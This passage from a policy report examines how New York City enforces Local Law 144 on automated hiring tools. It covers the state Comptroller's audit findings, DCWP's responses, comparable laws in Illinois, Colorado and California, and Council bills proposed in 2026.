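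Timko and Schmidt give the fullest summary of the state audit's findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells Local Law 144 audits and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) agrees on the main findings, though the firm advises employers on compliance.

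DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested whether a complaint would reach it. They called 311, the city's line for information and complaints, and 75% of their calls about AEDTs never got to DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a blog post by an IT vendor, says that staff made 12 test calls, of which three were routed correctly, and that there were two real complaints in two years. A blog is a weak source for these counts, but three correctly routed calls out of 12 is consistent with the 75% failure rate DLA Piper gives.

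Few applicants would have known to complain, because rejected applicants usually can't tell whether the employer used software in the decision, let alone whether it gave the software's output more weight than any other factor.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential violations, none of them proved, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not used its own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when it assessed the companies.

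All 32 companies DCWP reviewed had published audits, and their names came from lists by the Cornell and ACLU researchers. DCWP was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply, and the review could not have caught one that used a covered tool and posted nothing. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's staff said DCWP has that power but rarely uses it.

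The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. DCWP accepted ten and part of an eleventh.

| Subject | What the Comptroller recommended | DCWP's response |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving complaints | Publish clear instructions, route complaints by a standard procedure, train staff and track every case | Agreed to clearer instructions, training and tracking |
| Low number of complaints | Find out why there are so few | Declined |
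| Reviewing bias audits | Consult the technology office and follow a structured procedure | Agreed, and will monitor whether audits are renewed each year |
| Investigating employers | Interview staff, watch the tool work and read its documentation | Agreed |
| Finding violations without a complaint | Use research and leads from other agencies | Declined |
| The potential violations already identified | Investigate them | Declined to investigate them all, but may review some |

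DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak because a complaint line that loses three calls in four will produce little evidence, and so will a review limited to companies that have published audits. This doesn't prove that violations are widespread, since many employers may be exempt. Research into the missing complaints and a search for unreported violators would do the most to settle the question, but both are among the proposals DCWP turned down.

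### DCWP's defense

The argument about resources is stronger. Commissioner Mayuga made it in June 2025, six months before the Comptroller published the audit, and said that DCWP also lacked expertise in AI and discrimination. Mayuga told the City Council committee that DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints, and promised to keep taking "an education-first approach". The department had sent information about the law to community and faith groups, business associations, elected officials and community boards.

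Starting with education makes sense when a law is new and its central term is unclear. But two years later, the Comptroller's staff judged DCWP's outreach minimal. Mayuga emphasized that the technology office had helped with the rules, but DCWP had made little use of that office in enforcing them.

A lack of resources did not stop DCWP from bringing large cases under other laws. In 2025 it recovered a record $44.4 million for more than 24,000 workers, mostly through a settlement with Starbucks over work schedules. Those laws let the agency win money for workers, while Local Law 144 provides no compensation for applicants, so an agency short of staff would have had good reason to put the other cases first.

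### Enforcement under Levine

Mayuga's successor, Sam Levine, has more resources. Before taking office, Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he wanted to double the agency's budget, as Streetsblog New York City's *Mamdani Appoints Pro-Labor Lawyer To Run Worker Protection Agency* reported. In March 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026) described a preliminary budget of $74.7 million for the coming fiscal year, with 484 authorized positions. When Levine returned to the Council in May, the budget was $78.5 million, with 561 positions, the most the agency has ever had. The city plans to add 181 positions by fiscal 2029.

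Much of this growth was in positions not yet filled. DCWP had 409 people on staff in May, 16 fewer than in March, and Levine said the first new positions would go toward carrying out major new laws. Neither testimony mentions Local Law 144.

The agency's approach has changed faster than its size. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a suit to shut down a delivery company and hold its chief executive liable. DCWP also won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees. Local Law 144 also covers employment agencies, but that case did not involve software.

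In September 2026, DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million for underpaying delivery workers or paying them late. It is the biggest labor enforcement action in the city's history, according to *DoorDash to pay $131.5 million to delivery workers, admitting it 'screwed up'* (Wuthmann, 2026). The company must also give the city its pay data every month for three years. A new data research division at DCWP helped recover the money, and Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that it will concentrate on wage and hour cases. The division could use the same skills to check bias audits, but employers do not have to send DCWP their audits or the data behind them.

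Levine has said more about AI in general. On 30 September 2026, at the CUNY School of Law, he set out the administration's strategy for regulating it. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that he emphasized enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 is one of the city's few laws specifically about AI.

As of early December 2026, almost three and a half years after enforcement began, there is no known penalty, settlement or lawsuit under Local Law 144. DCWP may have warned employers privately. Timko and Schmidt refer to "rare" enforcement actions during the period the Comptroller examined, but they name no employer or fine.

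## How has the law influenced others, and how might it be changed?

Legislators in New Jersey and New York State have copied parts of Local Law 144 into bills for private employers, but those bills have not become law. Illinois, Colorado and California have since regulated the same kind of software, but none of them requires an independent bias audit or makes employers publish results.

### Which measures drew on New York City's text

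Judging by its wording, New Jersey's A4909, introduced in December 2022, was clearly based on a draft of New York City's law that the City Council had already abandoned. The bill copied the draft's phrase "any term, condition or privilege of employment" and its ban on selling a hiring tool unless it had recently been audited for bias and came with free annual audits. The bill died when the legislative session ended in January 2024.

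New York State's S7623, a 2023 bill that also failed, drew on the enacted law instead. It repeated the city's exclusions for junk email filters, calculators and spreadsheets, and called for bias audits. But it would have covered more tools, because it dropped the word "substantially" from the city's definition and applied to those used to "assist or replace" decision making.

Local Law 144 probably influenced a later state bill, A768, though less directly. Assemblymember Alex Bores based most of the bill on Colorado's 2024 law, then added "bias and governance" audits by independent auditors, which Colorado did not require. The bill went to a committee in January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *Enacts the "New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act"* (2025).

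Two other state measures only resemble the city's law. One, a bill summarized in BillTrack50's *NY A10251* (2026), would require employers to give written notice of automated systems and would provide remedies for violations. The other, recorded in BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026), was enacted in February 2026 but concerns public bodies. Its amendments cover how counties, cities, school districts and public universities use "automated employment decision-making tools" and AI systems.

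The Council has also reused Local Law 144's definition of an AEDT, which is in section 20-870 of the city's Administrative Code. Local Law 25 of 2026, printed in New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), uses that definition in ordering a study of how such tools affect employees. The study could therefore look at more tools than employers have to audit, because the narrow three-case test is in DCWP's rules and not in section 20-870.

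The Illinois, Colorado and California texts do not mention New York City. Illinois and California extended their existing discrimination laws to AI, while Colorado wrote a general law on high-risk AI that also covers lending, housing and health care. Their drafters may have learned from New York City's difficulties, but the texts alone do not show whether they did.

### How the laws compare

Colorado's SB 24-205 never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, a less strict law that takes effect in January 2027. In the table, "deployers" are businesses that use a system, including employers.

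| Measure and status | Binds | Applies when | Requires | What the public sees | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (in force) | Employers, employment agencies | Output meets one of DCWP's three tests | Yearly independent bias audit; notice | Summary of results | The city |
| Illinois, HB 3773 (in force since January 2026) | Employers | Employer uses AI in hiring, promotion, firing or other employment decisions | No discriminatory effect; notice | Nothing | State human rights agency; individuals, after filing a charge |
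| Colorado, SB 24-205 (replaced) | Developers and deployers | AI is a substantial factor in an important decision | Impact assessments; risk management; notice | General statement about systems in use | Attorney general |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Developers and deployers | Technology materially influences an important decision | Notice; explanation of adverse decisions; human review | No assessments or results | Attorney general |
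| California civil rights regulations (in force since October 2025) | Employers and their agents, who can include vendors | Software makes or facilitates an employment decision | No discrimination; four years of records | Nothing | Civil Rights Department; individuals |
| New Jersey, A4909 (died January 2024) | Mainly vendors | Tool automatically filters candidates | Bias audit before sale; notice | Nothing; the buyer gets the results | State labor department |
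| New York State, A768 (in committee in January 2026) | Developers and deployers | AI is a substantial factor in an important decision | Independent audits; risk management; notice | General statement about systems in use | Attorney general |

No other measure in the table adopted DCWP's test of whether a score outweighs every other factor. An employer that gives a résumé ranking and an interview equal weight needs no audit in New York City. In Illinois it must tell people that it uses AI, and in California the discrimination rules cover the ranking because it facilitates the decision. Colorado's new law would probably cover the ranking too, since a ranking can materially influence a decision without being the biggest factor.

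The other states have been less successful at avoiding reliance on employers' own judgment. A Colorado employer must decide whether its software materially influences a decision, and if an Illinois employer wrongly gives no notice, outsiders can find as little as they could in New York City. But in Illinois and California, an employer can be liable for a discriminatory result whether or not it thought the software mattered much, and a rejected applicant who sues can demand the employer's records.

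California also encourages employers to test their tools without requiring it. Under its regulations, an employer accused of discrimination can point to its anti-bias testing, and a court can consider how good the testing was and what the employer did about the results. An employer in New York City that tests a covered tool must publish the figures and gets no comparable credit if someone sues.

### Should employers have to publish audits?

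The main argument for publishing audits is that discrimination law depends on evidence that applicants rarely have. A woman rejected by a résumé ranker does not know how it treated other women. *Null Compliance* explains that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, would typically have to pursue a complaint to get this information. A published audit provides it before anyone complains.

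The paper also describes a theory of how publication could change behavior. Applicants would learn which employers use tools with poor results, and employers and vendors would respond by choosing fairer ones. Requiring outside audits creates a market for auditors, as earlier laws did in accounting and pollution control, and gives them a chance to develop their methods.

But few applicants can use the information in this way. Someone who needs a job may not be able to turn down an employer over an impact ratio. Even an applicant with other offers can't tell whether a tool with a ratio of 0.85 is less biased than the recruiter it replaced, since no law requires employers to disclose how biased their human reviewers are.

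Having to publish audits also gives employers a reason not to look for bias. *Null Compliance* cites economic research finding that firms report on themselves only when doing so would hurt them less than staying silent. It also cites an older idea from social science, the "trapped administrator" whose interests depend on preventing research. No federal agency has offered a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability, to employers that publish audits under a local law, and the city cannot create one for federal claims.

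This is a serious objection to publishing audit results, but a weaker one to the audits themselves. Employers could file their results confidentially with a regulator, which would reduce the legal risk. The public would then have to trust the regulator to act on them, which would be difficult after DCWP's first two years of enforcement.

Employers also do not have to act on a bad bias audit result, which a planning document from the City of New York (2025) lists among the law's limitations. Requiring a minimum impact ratio would fix this, but it would also give employers with poor results more reason to claim that their tools are exempt. The requirement would therefore work only alongside a broader definition of the tools covered or better investigations.

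### Proposals for Local Law 144 itself

Local Law 144, sections 20-870 to 20-874 of the Administrative Code, has no known amendments as of early December 2026. Most of the ideas for changing it are at least as old as the law, and some could be adopted without the City Council.

| Change | Who has asked for it | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover any output that is an important factor in a decision | Center for Democracy & Technology | DCWP, by changing its rules |
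| Test for bias against more groups | New York Civil Liberties Union, Data & Society | Arguably DCWP; certainly the Council |
| Put duties on vendors | The Council's own first draft | The Council |
| Let applicants sue under the law | Eleven civil rights groups in 2020 | The Council |
| Look for violations without waiting for complaints | State Comptroller | DCWP, though the Council could spell out its powers |

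The first change would probably have the largest effect. DCWP wrote the three-case test itself, so it could replace the test after a new round of public comment. It would then face the objection business groups raised in 2023, that nobody can say exactly when a factor is important. Illinois avoids this problem because its law applies whenever an employer uses AI for an employment decision.

Giving vendors legal duties would put responsibility on the companies that know the software best. According to *Null Compliance*, most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the model's inner workings or training data. The paper also notes that the city can legally regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. A rule covering sales in the city, like the one in the first draft, might partly avoid this problem.

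One of the AI bills before the Council in October 2026, Int. 2602, resembles the 2020 draft but covers AI in general. It would require third-party validation before anyone markets, sells or deploys an AI system. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this could amount to advance approval, even for low-risk software. The Chamber would limit the duty to high-risk uses and replace approval with risk assessments and documentation. Hiring might well count as high-risk, so even the Chamber's version could leave vendors of hiring tools with new duties. The Chamber's testimony does not mention Local Law 144.

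A public registry would make audits easier to find. *Null Compliance* lists the lack of a central repository among the choices that shaped the law's results. The city already has a partial model in Local Law 35 of 2022, which requires its agencies to report their algorithmic tools to the Office of Technology and Innovation every year. According to the City of New York, 14 agencies used such tools in 2023.

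A registry of audits would not solve null compliance, though, because an employer missing from it might still be exempt. To solve it, the Council would have to require employers that use no covered tool to say so in a statement. A company that uses hiring software but considers it exempt might have to name the product and explain how recruiters use it. This would add paperwork for thousands of employers, many of which do nothing the law was meant to regulate, so the Council might limit the requirement to large ones. But DCWP could prove a false statement much more easily than it can now prove a missing audit.

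### Bills before the Council in 2026

Int. 919 is the bill that comes closest to addressing the law's enforcement problems. Council Member Julie Won introduced it on 20 May 2026, and it was in committee in June. It would set up an office of artificial intelligence oversight inside DCWP, with a director and an online complaint portal, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). Queens Ledger's *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill* lists other tasks for the office, including warning the public about AI and recommending new rules to DCWP.

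Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that supporters see the bill as a way to address gaps in enforcing Local Law 144. Hoodline labels the article AI-assisted, so it is weak evidence of the sponsors' motives. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. It would also handle complaints about "consumer protection laws". This phrase may not include a hiring law, although New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* placed the AEDT provisions in the same chapter of the code as the city's Consumer Protection Law.

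Even if the phrase does cover hiring, a better portal would not help applicants who have no idea that software rejected them.

The Public Advocate, an elected official who can introduce bills in the Council, took a broader approach in September 2026. New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes Local Law 144 as a first in the nation and an example of how cities and states are regulating AI without a comprehensive national law. Its recommendations, as summarized in BKReader's *NYC Public Advocate Releases Report on AI Governance*, include consent before organizations collect sensitive data, standards for the city's AI purchases, worker protections and public education. None of those in the summary would amend the hiring law. (BKReader wrongly describes that law as a ban on automated employment decisions.)

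Public Advocate Jumaane Williams had already introduced a bill in February that, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 708* (2026), would require notice and consent before anyone uses New Yorkers' personal or sensitive information to train AI. The bill might affect vendors that train hiring tools on applicants' résumés, but it would not require them to test for bias.

The POWER Act could change more. Introduced on 8 October 2026 as Int. 1105, it would let injured people sue businesses over unfair, deceptive, abusive or "unlawful" practices. The examples in NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act Allowing New Yorkers to Sue* (2026) involve landlords, lenders and for-profit schools rather than hiring tools. However, the law firm Ballard Spahr points out in Legal 500's *New York City's Proposed POWER Act* (2026) that the bill does not define "unlawful", which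 could extend it well beyond ordinary consumer protection.

If courts read the word broadly, using an AEDT without an audit might qualify. An applicant could then seek damages and $2,500 per violation, compared with the $1,500 maximum the city can now collect for itself. The applicant would still have to show an injury, which is difficult for someone who cannot see how the tool affected the decision. Nonprofits might have an easier time, because the bill would let them bring some claims on behalf of the general public. A group that found an employer had skipped the audit could perhaps sue without first finding a rejected applicant, then use the suit to demand records of how the employer used its software.

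This would give the civil rights groups much of what they asked for in 2020, but it depends on an untested reading of one word. The Council could remove the doubt by naming Local Law 144 in the bill. According to WilmerHale, the POWER Act was still pending on 17 November.
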